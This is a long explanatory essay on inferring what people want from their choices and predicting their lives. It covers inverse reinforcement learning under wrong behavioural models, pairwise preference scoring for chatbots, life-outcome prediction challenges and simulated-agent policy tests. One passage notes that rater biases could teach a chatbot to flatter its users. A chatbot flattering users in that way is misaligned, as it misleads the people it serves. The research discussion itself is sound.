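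The sensible explanation of a person's choices is probably longer, because it also has to specify the person's biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what someone wants would have to include many such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible explanation is longer, but they do not prove it.

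A second result does not depend on that step. If we reverse the sign of every reward in any explanation and make the planner pursue the opposite of the rewards it receives, the two changes cancel out. The behaviour stays the same, and the program is hardly any longer. The observer therefore cannot use simplicity to determine whether the sleeper wants to get up early or wants not to. An AI system that picked the wrong sign would work against the person it was meant to help.

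The proof assumes a programming language in which operations like reversing a sign are short. This is true of ordinary languages, though someone could invent one in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. A more important limit is that nobody has to start from behaviour and simplicity alone. People judge each other's mistakes all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not get from observation, and hope that a few such assumptions would be enough for an AI system too.

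For example, the sleeper might tell a friend, "I wish I had got up." This is good evidence if the observer assumes that people usually mean such remarks, though it is weaker than it looks, because people's judgements of their own values can change with something as trivial as the order of the questions. It would still rule out most of the silly explanations, so the theorem is better read as a reason to choose assumptions carefully than to give up.

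### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Suppose the observer does assume a standard model, and the model is wrong. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out exactly which errors each model can have while the inferred rewards still meet a given standard, assuming unlimited data. The looser of their two standards requires only that the inferred rewards make the same policies best as the true rewards do, while the stricter one requires that both rank all possible policies in the same order.

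The optimality model allows for no errors by either standard. An observer who assumes that people are perfectly rational must treat whatever they do as best for them, and so must conclude that a driver who keeps taking a slow road out of habit enjoys slow roads.

Under the looser standard, the Boltzmann model gives the right answer for anyone who takes the best action most often and every other action at least occasionally, whatever the exact percentages. Under the stricter standard, it gives the right answer only if nothing in the model is wrong except the value of β.

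Suppose a canteen serves three lunches worth 3, 2 and 0 units to a customer. The customer picks the best lunch 50% of the time, the second best 20% of the time, and the worst 30% of the time because it is nearest the door. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will correctly identify the favourite but rank the worst lunch second. This error does no harm while the favourite is in stock, but when it runs out, staff who rely on the ranking will recommend the worst lunch instead of the second best.

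None of the standard models is robust to a wrong *discount factor*, which is the weight a person gives to rewards one step later compared with rewards now, or to a wrong description of what actions lead to. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that even small errors in these two things can do serious damage, though in 2023 they had presumed the damage would be little. They measure the error in the inferred rewards on a scale from 0, where the inferred and true rewards rank all policies alike, to 1, where the rankings are opposite. However small the mistake in the discount factor, an observer cannot guarantee an error below 0.5.

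An example shows how this can happen. Suppose a treat brings pleasure today and a cost tomorrow, and the observer sees that someone is indifferent to it. The observer assumes that tomorrow counts for 98% as much as today, and so concludes that the cost is 1/0.98 times the pleasure. The person's indifference does not reveal the size of either. A pleasure of 1,000 units and a cost of 1,020.4 fit as well as a pleasure of 1 and a cost of 1.02. But suppose tomorrow really counts for 99%. To this person, a treat with the larger numbers would be worth

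1,000 − 0.99 × 1,020.4 = −10.2 units

The observer has inferred rewards that would make the person avoid the treat, although the person is indifferent. With the smaller numbers, the mistake would be only about 0.01 units. An observer who knew in advance that no treat is worth more than 10 units could not be wrong by more than about 0.1. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that limiting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, if the true rewards are within the limits.

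The discount factor is hard to get right. Published estimates for people vary widely, and much behavioural research suggests that people do not discount the future at a constant rate.

### Can small errors stay small?

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether inferring rewards with a nearly correct behavioural model gives nearly correct results. They prove two theorems that suggest opposite answers.

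The pessimistic theorem applies when people choose from a continuous range, such as thermostat settings from 0 to 1. Suppose someone sets the dial to 0.8, and an observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that they like warmth. The person actually likes the cold, but has an odd attraction to settings very close to 0.8. This band is so narrow that it hardly affects the overall probabilities, so the observer's model is almost exactly right by the usual measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The observer is still wrong about what the person likes, because the one choice they saw was inside the band.

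Hong and colleagues prove that for any set of observed choices, any assumed model and any margin of error above zero, there is a possible person whose behaviour the model matches to within that margin, but for whom the squared error in the inferred rewards is more than half the largest possible. The error can be arbitrarily large if there is no limit to what people might want.

The person in this proof is very contrived, since their quirk has to match the choices that the observer happened to record. The optimistic theorem rules out such people by assuming *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that as one thing becomes more rewarding, an action that has started to lose favour cannot come back into favour. For example, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. Under this assumption,

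average squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the true and assumed behaviour

where c measures how sharply the observed behaviour points to one set of rewards. If researchers halve the divergence by improving the behavioural model, they halve the limit on the squared error.

The smaller the divergence, the more reassuring this result is. Hong and colleagues also give an upper bound on the divergence when the observer assumes the wrong discount factor. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 200. By comparison, the divergence between a true response rate of 60% and an assumed one of 50% was 0.02 in the reminder-letter example. The bound is correct, but far too loose to be useful when the people being modelled care about the distant future.

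Experiments gave better results than the formula guarantees. Hong and colleagues simulated short-sighted people, people who misjudged how the world works, and people who were still learning a task. They also asked ten real people to play *Lunar Lander*, a computer game about steering a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. An observer who assumed they were near-perfect pilots misjudged where they were trying to land. This error shrank steadily as the researchers made the assumed behaviour more like the players' real behaviour.

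Skalse and Abate object that strong log-concavity is hard to interpret and that nobody has shown it to be typical. Hong and colleagues themselves found a simple navigation problem that violates it. Skalse and Abate also object to measuring error by the distance between two sets of rewards. Suppose someone likes tea 0.01 units more than coffee, and an observer concludes that they like it 0.01 units less. The distance is tiny, but the observer has the preference backwards.

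That objection is right about the order, but a person who hardly cares which drink they get loses little from the mistake. Most of the disagreement comes from how much the observer knows beforehand. In *Lunar Lander*, the observer had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad. Skalse and Abate allow for almost any wants, so their observer can go wrong in many more ways. An AI assistant would know more beforehand than their observer does, but it would have to infer far more than one number.

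### When it is better not to guess

A wrong model can also leave an observer worse off than no model. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with different biases by changing a standard formula for rational planning one part at a time. Some were short-sighted, some too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over chance events. One set of tests had 64 possible reward functions, so an observer who learned nothing would give the true one a probability of 1/64.

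Observers who wrongly assumed noisy rationality could end up giving the agent less of what it wanted than if they had ignored its behaviour altogether. They became confident in a wrong answer, like the agency that grew surer of a 50% response rate with every letter it sent.

Observers could often avoid this by knowing what kind of bias a person had, even if their estimate of its strength was wrong. Even with the wrong formula for short-sightedness, observers who knew that someone was short-sighted also did better than those who assumed noisy rationality.

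Chan and colleagues also found that an irrational person can reveal more about what they want than a rational one, if the observer understands the irrationality. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so an observer who began with four possible sets of wants learned almost nothing. A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed and merged if they did not, which narrowed the four possibilities to about two.

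Random slips can help in the same way. If someone always chooses tea, the observer learns only that they prefer it. If they choose it 73% of the time, the observer can also estimate how much they prefer it, provided that noisy rationality is the right model. These benefits depend on knowing the bias precisely, and Chan and colleagues tested only simulated people. Such a test is hard to run with real people because the experimenter doesn't know for certain what they want.

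### The shopper who missed the cheap peanuts

An observer may also be wrong about which options a person considered. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020) imagine a robot watching someone shop. The supermarket sells a cheap packet of peanuts in dull packaging and an expensive one that is flashier and contains fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy packet and buys it. The robot assumes that the shopper compared the two, so it concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

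With some made-up numbers, the Boltzmann formula shows how quickly the robot can become sure of this. Suppose β is 1 and the robot starts out thinking it equally likely that the shopper prefers the cheap packet by 2 units or the flashy one by 2 units. Each time the shopper buys the flashy packet, the odds that they prefer it grow about 7.4-fold, so after three purchases they are about 400 to 1. The robot could find its mistake by holding up both packets and asking which one the shopper prefers.

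Freedman and colleagues simulated many mistakes of this kind in small artificial worlds. Most did no harm, and the median loss was zero in every category, because the robot's beliefs usually did not change enough to alter its actions. One of their theorems shows that if the person would choose the same thing from either set of options, random mistakes about the set cancel out on average.

Harm is most likely when the person never considered the best option but the robot infers that they rejected it. In one simulation, people considered only routes that ended at a marked goal, although they would have done better to stay away from it and avoid some lava. The robot took their walk through the lava as evidence of what they wanted, so it performed badly. In the most extreme cases, the robot learned the opposite of what was true.

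### One score for everyone

Chatbot developers use the same kind of inference on a much larger scale. They show people two answers to a question, ask which is better, and fit a score to each answer with the *Bradley–Terry model*:

probability that a person picks A over B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

This is the Boltzmann formula with two options and β set to 1. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. The standard method fits one set of scores to everybody's choices. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (Aiyer and Shao, 2026) describes this method as treating differences between people as noise around a shared ranking.

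Suppose 70% of people prefer answer A by 1 unit and 30% prefer answer B by 5 units. Each person chooses according to the formula, using their own preferences. Those in the larger group pick A 73.1% of the time, and those in the smaller group pick it 0.7% of the time. Overall, A wins

0.7 × 73.1% + 0.3 × 0.7% = 51.4%

of the comparisons. The scores that fit this result put A ahead by ln(0.514/0.486), or about 0.055. But the average preference is

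0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 5 = −0.8

so B is better on average by 0.8 units. A developer who gives everyone the answer with the higher score will choose A, and lose 80 units for every hundred people.

The error arises because choices reveal little about how strong a preference is once it is fairly strong. Someone who prefers B by 5 units already picks it 99.3% of the time, so someone who prefers it by 50 units can hardly pick it more often.

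Saying that B is better on average assumes that units are comparable across people. In this model, units measure how consistently a person chooses, since anyone who prefers A by one unit picks it 73% of the time. Averaging them therefore assumes that equally consistent people feel equally strongly. But a careless rater who cares deeply about the answer may choose less consistently than a careful rater with a mild preference, and the model would then treat the careless rater's preference as the weaker one. Anyone who rejects such comparisons could reasonably say that A should win because 70% of people prefer it.

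Adding voters would not correct the error if each voted only once, as with the raters who disagreed about length. Aiyer and Shao report that Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang proved in 2025 that no method can recover the average preference in that case.

Two votes from each person would be enough to distinguish this divided population from a uniform one in which everyone prefers A by 0.055 units. About half of the people in the uniform population would vote the same way both times, compared with 72% in the divided one. But other populations would still look alike after two votes each, so a developer may need more votes from each person.

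Aiyer and Shao calculated how many times people must repeat a comparison to rank chatbots by average preference. The answer depends on the smallest gap between two chatbots' averages. With the most obvious method, which estimates each person's preference and takes the mean, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of repeats. They found better methods for which halving the gap adds only a fixed number of repeats, and proved that no method can do fundamentally better. One of these methods stops after a random number of repeats. In their simulations, it needed an average of 1 to 2.24 comparisons per person and task, though a few people had to answer many more times.

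Existing data are poorly suited to this. One early dataset from LM Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots' answers, contains 240,000 votes from 90,000 users. That is fewer than three votes per user on average, and they are spread over different questions and chatbots. The calculation also assumes that a person's repeated answers are independent of each other. Someone who sees the same two answers again may remember their earlier choice and repeat it, which would look like a strong preference.

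The simple method is enough when preferences are spread symmetrically around their average, because the answer that wins more comparisons is then also the better one on average. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a symmetry assumption in 2026 to recover average preferences. The 70/30 example breaks the symmetry because the minority feels much more strongly than the majority. The same could easily happen with a joke that most people find mildly funny and a few find deeply offensive.

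### Hard because close, or hard because hidden

When raters split almost evenly between two answers, a developer will usually conclude that the answers are about equally good. But the raters may have missed a large difference. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates comparisons that are hard because the answers are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. Xing's model adds two terms to the usual one:

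log-odds of picking A = default + attention × (true difference in value)

The true difference is the one raters would see if they considered everything relevant. The default covers habits such as favouring the longer or more confident answer.

Suppose A is 0.2 units better than B, and raters give the comparison their full attention, which counts as 1. The log-odds of picking A are 1 × 0.2 = 0.2, so 55% of raters pick A. Now suppose A is 4 units better because B contains a medical error, but the error is so hard to spot that attention is only 0.05. The log-odds are 0.05 × 4 = 0.2, so 55% pick A again. The Bradley–Terry model estimates the same small gap for both pairs.

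Even this small gap assumes that raters have no default. If they also favour B's confident tone by 0.5, the log-odds fall to −0.3 and most of them choose the answer with the error. The same weakness could teach a chatbot to flatter its users. Xing proves that choices alone cannot separate the three terms, because for any proposed true values, there are defaults that would explain the data perfectly. More data of the same kind cannot help, as with the sleeper and the alarm.

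Uneven attention can put the scores in the wrong order even if most raters are right about each pair. In one of Xing's examples, A is the best answer, B is second and C is worst. Raters pick A over B 60% of the time and A over C 60% of the time, but B's advantage over C is so obvious that they pick B 88% of the time. If each pair comes up 100 times, A wins 120 comparisons and B wins 128. When all pairs come up equally often, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by total wins, so it puts B first.

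Xing also looked for signs of this in real votes from Chatbot Arena, as LM Arena was then called. If the Bradley–Terry model is right, the log-odds around any loop of chatbots, from A to B to C and back to A, must add up to zero. Xing found that, in 15,001 votes on 32 chatbots, 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds did not fit this rule. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, and rarely more than 3.5%.

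The excess is therefore real but small, and a single score for each chatbot accounts for nearly all the variation in these votes. The excess doesn't prove that raters were inattentive, because mixing different people and questions can also create loops, as Xing acknowledges. The scores can also be wrong even when the model fits the votes well. In the 70/30 example, the model fits the votes perfectly and still picks the answer that is worse on average.

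### What the remedies cost

More attention from raters would help with hidden differences, and developers could encourage it by giving raters more time, more information or help from an AI system. Xing calculates how many votes are needed to learn which of two answers is better, if raters have no default and their level of attention is known. For the answer with the medical error, developers would need at least 82 votes to keep the chance of a mistake below 5%. If raters were twice as attentive, the minimum would fall to 21. Doubling attention therefore saves money if each vote becomes less than about four times as expensive. Xing has not yet tested how much raters' attention would increase with extra time or AI help.

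Developers could also record how long raters take or where they look, which can reveal things that the choice does not. Xing illustrates this with data from a simple visual task. Judging a long answer about medicine is very different, and the rater may be slow for reasons unrelated to the answer.

Researchers can also improve the behavioural model instead of the data. They have built models of people who discount the future unevenly or dislike risk, but somebody has to identify each bias first. Learning the biases from data would avoid this. Skalse and Abate report that one team tried to learn biases and rewards in separate steps and ran into serious practical difficulties. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that learning both at once from behaviour cannot work without further assumptions.

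Another option is to give up on a single ranking. Some researchers have produced separate chatbot rankings for different kinds of question, and others have used voting theory to find rankings that diverse users could accept. Separate rankings avoid some of the averaging, but each is noisier because it is based on less data, just as average scores are noisier for small schools.

Finally, an AI system can act as though the rewards it has inferred may be wrong. Skalse and Abate recommend this, along with checking the inferred rewards by hand and combining them with other sources of information. The drawback is similar to that of the pool manager's half-corrections. A cautious robot would keep asking about peanuts even after it had understood the shopper correctly, and some shoppers would find that more annoying than getting the wrong packet.

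## Large tests of how well people's lives can be predicted

If a controller's model of people is too simple, a more complex model should better predict what happens to them. Researchers can test this by building simple and complex models from the same records, using both to predict outcomes that were withheld from them, and comparing the errors. If the complex models do much better, the simple ones missed patterns that help with prediction.

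The best-known test of this kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, which Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes*. The data came from a long-running study of families, many with unmarried parents, who had a child in a large American city around 2000. The 160 teams received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, collected between the child's birth and age nine. They had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including school grades, eviction and material hardship.

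No team predicted any of the six outcomes accurately. The best entries predicted only slightly better than a regression with four variables: the mother's race, marital status and education at the child's birth, and an earlier measure of the outcome or of something close to it. Although the teams used very different methods, their predictions were closer to one another than the best ones were to the actual outcomes.

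### Hundreds of outcomes at once

The organisers might have picked six unusually difficult outcomes. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds...* (Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues, October 2026) covers 484 outcomes from the same study, ranging from how often a teenager eats breakfast to the household's income. The researchers prepared more than 15,000 features (variables to predict from), and their software trained up to 15,160 models for each outcome. It picked the best model using some of the families and scored it on others, because the top model out of thousands probably did well partly by luck.

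The score was R²:

R² = 1 − (the model's total squared error) / (the total squared error from predicting the average for everyone)

A perfect model has an R² of 1, and a model that does no better than predicting the average for everyone has an R² of 0. Suppose that predicting the average height for every teenager typically misses by 10 cm. A model with an R² of 0.03 would typically miss by about 9.8 cm, and one with an R² of 0.62 by about 6.2 cm.

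The median R² across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of them, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average for everyone. A few outcomes were much more predictable, such as whether the child's parents were married to each other (0.63), the teenager's height (0.62) and household income (0.53). Measures that combined several survey answers were a little more predictable than single answers, with a median of 0.06 against 0.02. Cantrell and colleagues had expected this, because combining answers cancels out some of the chance in each one.

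They also measured *skill*, a term from weather forecasting for how much a forecast improves on a very simple one. A forecaster in a desert may be right 95% of the time and still have no skill, if saying "dry" every day would be right just as often. They defined skill as the R² of the chosen model minus the R² of a regression using only the feature most closely related to the outcome. The median skill was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R² was 0.35, the median skill was 0.06. For household income, one feature did as well as the best model the software found.

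Skill was negative for 31% of outcomes, even though the software could have chosen the one-feature regression. It had so many models to choose from, and data on so few families, that it often chose one that had done well by luck.

Height was only an apparent exception, because the baseline was weak. The chosen model scored 0.62 and the one-feature regression 0.33, a skill of 0.29, but the regression used only the child's sex. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age nine, an obvious predictor of a teenager's height, the two-feature regression also scored 0.62. The high skill was therefore not evidence that the complex model had found hidden structure.

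Cantrell and colleagues acknowledge several limits to their results. They used standard methods and prepared the data automatically, so a specialist working on one outcome might do better, although their models roughly matched the Challenge winners on the five outcomes that both predicted. They predicted six years ahead, whereas social services often predict weeks or months ahead. Agencies may also have records on far more people, though usually with less about each. The test was easier than real use in one respect, because all the children were of the same generation, while an agency has to apply patterns from past cases to future ones. The results so far cover 2,121 families, which is half of the sample, and the researchers have kept the other half for a final check.

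### Missing facts, too few families, or chance

Low scores can have several causes. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, separate them by imagining a group of children whose recorded features are all identical. A model has to make the same prediction for all of them, and the best one is the group's average. The error therefore has two parts:

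expected squared error = irreducible error + learning error

Irreducible error is the average squared distance between the children's results and their group's average. Learning error is the squared distance between that average and the model's prediction. Suppose half of a group have a grade average of 2.5, half have 3.5, and the model predicts 2.8 for all of them. The group's average is 3.0, so the irreducible error is 0.5² = 0.25, the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.29.

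The word "irreducible" is a little misleading, because it applies only to a fixed set of features. The answers to another survey question might explain why half of the group did better. Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the survey had missed, including many whose children's grades were far from what the best Challenge model had predicted.

One girl said in a survey at age nine that she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest answer available. They fought physically, and her mother sometimes threw her out of the house. The model predicted a grade average of 2.71 out of 4, but she reported 1.25. Another girl did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbour had got her ready for school each morning, which no survey question covered. The model predicted 3.15 for a boy at an online school, but he got 1.75 in the one term that counted.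 He spent that term in the basement, where he often played video games, which nobody could have recorded in advance. His grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs.

These explanations are plausible, but the families gave them after they knew the outcomes. Some children lose a parent or play games all term and still get good grades. Forty families are enough to show that each kind of error exists, but too few to measure how much each contributes. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

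Collecting data on more families would reduce learning error but not irreducible error. Asking each family more questions would reduce irreducible error but could increase learning error, because there would be more relationships to estimate. Even with only 1,000 features, a linear model that includes every pairwise interaction has 500,500 parameters, and the Challenge provided 2,121 families from which to estimate them.

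### A whole country's records

A test in the Netherlands included far more people. *Births are difficult to predict* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a challenge in which 147 researchers predicted who would have a child between 2021 and 2023. Some teams used government registers covering the income, work, housing and family ties of about six million adults. Others used a survey that also covered health, values and plans, but they knew the outcomes of only 987 people when they built their models.

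The organisers scored the predictions by F1, which is 2*ab*/(*a* + *b*), where *a* is the share of actual parents that a model finds and *b* is the share of its predicted parents who had a child. The best register model found 64% of the parents, and 55% of the people it predicted to be parents had a child, so its F1 was 0.59.

| What the model used | Registers | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| A few demographic facts, such as age and partnership | 0.19 | 0.25 |
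| Only people's stated plans to have children | not recorded | 0.64 |
| The best model in the challenge | 0.59 | 0.76 |

Births were more common among the people surveyed, which raises the survey models' F1 scores. After Sivak and colleagues adjusted for this, the best survey model still scored 0.63. It also had a smaller error than the register model when both made predictions for the same people.

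The demographic regressions were too simple in this case, since the best models scored about three times as high. But asking people about their plans brought the score most of the way to the best survey result, and the most elaborate methods brought no improvement. With the registers, a language model and another neural network designed for life histories both scored 0.57, slightly below a standard method that combines many decision trees. So choosing the right information mattered more than using a complicated model.

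Small samples explain little of the remaining error. The best register model improved only marginally when given data on more than about 100,000 people, although its score fell to 0.50 when Sivak and colleagues cut its data to the size of the survey.

They also estimated how much of the error was due to chance. In their simulation, couples knew exactly whether they wanted a child and always acted on it, but the month of conception, miscarriage and contraceptive failure were random. Even a model with every relevant fact about these couples would score only 0.86 to 0.94 on the survey task, depending on how many births result from failed contraception. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) explain in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that if the best model is already close to such a ceiling, looking for a better one is a waste of effort. The Dutch models are not that close. Some of the gap is probably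 due to missing information and to chance events that the simulation left out, such as a break-up or a lost job. But some of what the simulation treats as chance may have genetic or environmental causes that researchers could one day measure.

Chance may matter more when people copy one another. *Exploring Limits to Prediction in Complex Social Systems* examines how widely posts spread on Twitter. In its simulations, even slight uncertainty about the quality of what people shared greatly lowered the best possible accuracy of predictions.

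### Newer methods

The strongest evidence for richer models comes from Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026), who built *LifeSentence* by further training a language model on the life histories of about 65,000 people in a German survey. They gave it a person's history up to a random point and had it predict the next recorded event and the person's age at the time. It got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for the best alternative and 8.6% for logistic regression, a standard simple method.

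Most of the improvement was in the timing. LifeSentence predicted the type of event correctly 61.6% of the time, against 58.2% for the best alternative and 52.9% for logistic regression. The task is also easier than predicting a child's grades six years ahead, because some events follow a fixed order, such as the end of military service, which nearly always comes straight after its start. When Liu and colleagues asked for the date of a particular future event, the model was wrong by 4.2 years on average. Still, an agency that needed to know when people would next change jobs or retire would get much less accurate predictions from logistic regression.

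Better data may help as much as better methods. *Large language models predict cognition and education* reports that language models given essays by British people born in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments did. Essays can contain information that tick-box questions don't capture. According to the paper, results for this generation may not apply to today's pupils.

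*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives* (2023) applied a neural network to Danish national registers to predict deaths and personality. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) report in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that the network predicted deaths better than simple alternatives but was right only about 78% of the time. They also cite a study of people in their forties that predicted hourly wages with an R² of 0.53.

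Freiesleben and Zezulka think the evidence from the Challenge supports the claim that predictions from the data usually available will probably be poor, particularly for young and disadvantaged people. They conclude that it does not prove that lives are inherently unpredictable, because the families were poorer and less settled than most, 15 is a volatile age, and there were few families relative to the number of variables. Their narrower claim about available data seems right, and it matters most to a controller who has to act on the records available now.

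### Why a simple model can predict better

Simple models often keep up with complex ones because learning error itself has two parts. Imagine rebuilding a model many times, each time from a new sample. *Bias* is the difference between its average prediction and the right one, and *variance* is how much its predictions change from sample to sample. The full formula is

expected squared error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

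Suppose a ministry wants to predict a school's pass rate next year. The national pass rate is 70%, but each pupil at this school has a 75% chance of passing. A simple model predicts 70% for every school. That is 5 points below this school's expected rate, so the model has a squared bias of 25 but no variance. A more flexible model predicts that each school will repeat last year's result. It has no bias, but it has variance because last year's result was partly luck. The table gives the expected errors in squared percentage points.

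| Pupils taking the exam each year | Prediction | Irreducible error | Bias² | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | national rate | 94 | 25 | 0 | 119 |
| 20 | last year's result | 94 | 0 | 94 | 188 |
| 500 | national rate | 4 | 25 | 0 | 29 |
| 500 | last year's result | 4 | 0 | 4 | 8 |

The simple model is better for the school with 20 pupils, even though it is wrong about the school. The two models do equally well at 75 pupils, and the flexible one is better above that. A model can therefore be too simple for one school and too complicated for another, even if the two schools are equally good.

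The psychologist Robyn Dawes made the case for crude models in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). For example, a university can predict how well applicants will do at graduate school by putting their test scores and past grades on a common scale and adding them up. Dawes reported that sums like this usually predicted better than experts' judgement. When there were few past cases to learn from, equal weights could also predict better than weights estimated by regression. Equal weights are slightly biased, but they have no variance because nobody estimates them from data. Someone still has to choose the right facts and know whether each is a good or a bad sign.

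The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues went further, with rules of thumb that ignore most of the facts. Their rule "take the best" compares two options on the most reliable clue and uses the next clue only if they tie. To guess which of two cities is larger, a person might ask whether either is a national capital, and consider their football teams only if neither is. In their tests on a range of data sets, regression fitted the known cases better, but take the best predicted new ones slightly better.

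Rules like these have a bigger advantage with small samples than with large ones, as the school with 500 pupils shows. A simple rule also does badly if it leaves out the fact that matters, which for the Dutch demographic regressions was people's plans.

### Acting on weak predictions

When all the available models predict poorly, a controller's mistakes come from treating any of their predictions as reliable knowledge about a person, not from choosing a simple model. Salganik and colleagues recommend that policymakers check whether a model is accurate enough for the decision at hand, and whether a complex model beats a simple one or an expert by enough to justify its cost.

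A prediction with a low R² can still be useful. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* warns that R² is hard to compare across yes-or-no outcomes that aren't equally common. In the Challenge data, 6% of families faced eviction. Suppose a model picks out a tenth of families with a 24% risk, while the rest have a 4% risk. Its R² is about 0.06, yet the tenth it picks out includes 40% of the families who will be evicted. A charity could use the model to decide whom to offer free legal advice, but if a landlord used it to turn families away, 76 of every 100 families rejected would not have been evicted.

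Many controllers need only totals, which are much easier to predict than individual outcomes. If each of 100,000 people independently has a 15% chance of having a child, the number who do will almost certainly be between 14,600 and 15,400, even if nobody can predict which people will. A city can use that range to plan its nurseries, although a recession that affects everybody's plans at once could make the forecast wrong.

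Predicting an outcome is also different from predicting what an intervention will do. Suppose tutoring would cut the risk of failing an exam from 80% to 75% for one group of pupils, and from 40% to 20% for another. A school that gives its 100 tutoring places to the pupils at highest risk prevents 5 failures, but it would prevent 20 by giving them to the other group. A perfect model of who will fail would not show this, because it contains nothing about how pupils respond to tutoring.

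A policy can also work well even if individual results remain almost unpredictable. Suppose tutoring raises every pupil's chance of passing from 50% to 60%, and a school gives it to a random half of its pupils. Knowing which pupils had tutoring predicts who passes with an R² of only 0.01, the same as the median skill that Cantrell and colleagues found. But tutoring produces ten extra passes for every hundred pupils who get it, and a randomised trial with about 400 pupils in each group would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

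## Experiments with simulated people

A randomised trial takes time and money, and a trial of a bad policy can hurt the people who take part. Some researchers therefore test policies on simulated people first. Every simulated person contains a behavioural model, so the results help a controller only if that model resembles real people in the ways that matter for the policy.

### The AI Economist

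The best-known early example came from Salesforce, an American software company. *The AI Economist* (Zheng, Trott and colleagues, 2020) describes a computer game in which four simulated workers collect wood and stone, trade them, and build houses for coins. The workers differ in skill, so some earn more than others for the same house. A simulated planner sets an income tax rate for each of seven brackets and shares the revenue equally among the workers.

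The workers and the planner both learn by trial and error. Each worker tries to end up with as many coins as possible after tax for as little effort as possible. The planner looks for the tax rates that give the highest value of

equality × total income

where equality is one minus the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. This *two-level learning* is unstable. Whenever the planner changes the rates, the workers' old habits stop being the best ones, and until they adapt, the planner gets a misleading picture of what the new rates do. Zheng and colleagues therefore trained the workers without any taxes first. They then capped the planner's rates at 10% and gradually raised the cap to 100%.

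Compared with no taxes, the planner's final rates made incomes 47% more equal and cut total income by 11%. The combined score was 16% higher than under the Saez formula, a leading method from economic theory. The planner set a high rate on incomes above 510 coins, a lower rate on incomes between 160 and 510, and rates that varied unevenly on incomes below 160. Part of the gain came from trade. Under the planner's rates, the most skilled worker bought more wood and stone from the others and collected less itself than it did under the Saez rates.

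The workers also learned to avoid tax by alternating between high and low incomes. Suppose the rate is 50% on the first 100 coins and 20% on anything above that. A worker who earns 100 coins in each of two periods pays 100 in tax, but one who earns 200 in the first period and nothing in the second pays only 70. The planner's rates still worked well when workers avoided tax this way.

In a longer version of the work, also called *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) argue that the method escapes the Lucas critique because the workers adapt to every new policy. But the simulated workers adapt as rational agents, and real people may adapt differently.

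Zheng and colleagues tested this in 2020 by paying people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small online jobs, to play the game in groups of four. The researchers had to remove trading because they could not design a usable way for people to do it. They also divided the income brackets by three because people earned less than the simulated workers. The 16% advantage did not reappear. On the combined score, the planner's rates did about as well as the Saez rates and American federal rates, and clearly better only than having no taxes. They beat all the alternatives on a different score that gave more weight to poorer players.

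People also behaved in ways that the simulated workers never had. They blocked each other's access to wood and stone, and some trapped other players in corners. Zheng and colleagues think the lack of trading partly explains this. They left out 14 of the 125 games because total income was very low, mainly to exclude players who had lost their connection or did not take part. The same rule could also have excluded games in which blocking had kept income low.

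In their 2020 paper, Zheng and colleagues wrote that they did not endorse the tax rates for the real economy, and acknowledged that their simulation was small and left out how people feel about one another. In their 2021 paper, they added that nobody should apply the conclusions to any real economy, and that deciding how realistic a simulation must be would require wide consultation. They still hoped that better simulations would one day help governments.

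### Language models as stand-ins

Language models learn from text by people who are often spiteful, confused or generous, so they might simulate people more realistically than models of rational workers do. In 2025, Karten and colleagues built a successor to the AI Economist in which a planner sets taxes for language-model workers matched to census data, according to *Position: Predicting AI's Impact on Labor*. Researchers have also tested a universal basic income on more than 10,000 simulated people, and ways to reduce vaccine hesitancy on others, according to *Conditional Endorsement* (2026). That paper also reports that even agents with census profiles sometimes acted out of character.

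The most ambitious version is the *digital twin*, a language model given one person's data and told to answer as that person would. Companies already sell twins for market research. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of twins so far. They used an existing panel of Americans who had each answered more than 500 questions about their personality, finances, reasoning and background. They gave each person's answers to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had it answer as that person.

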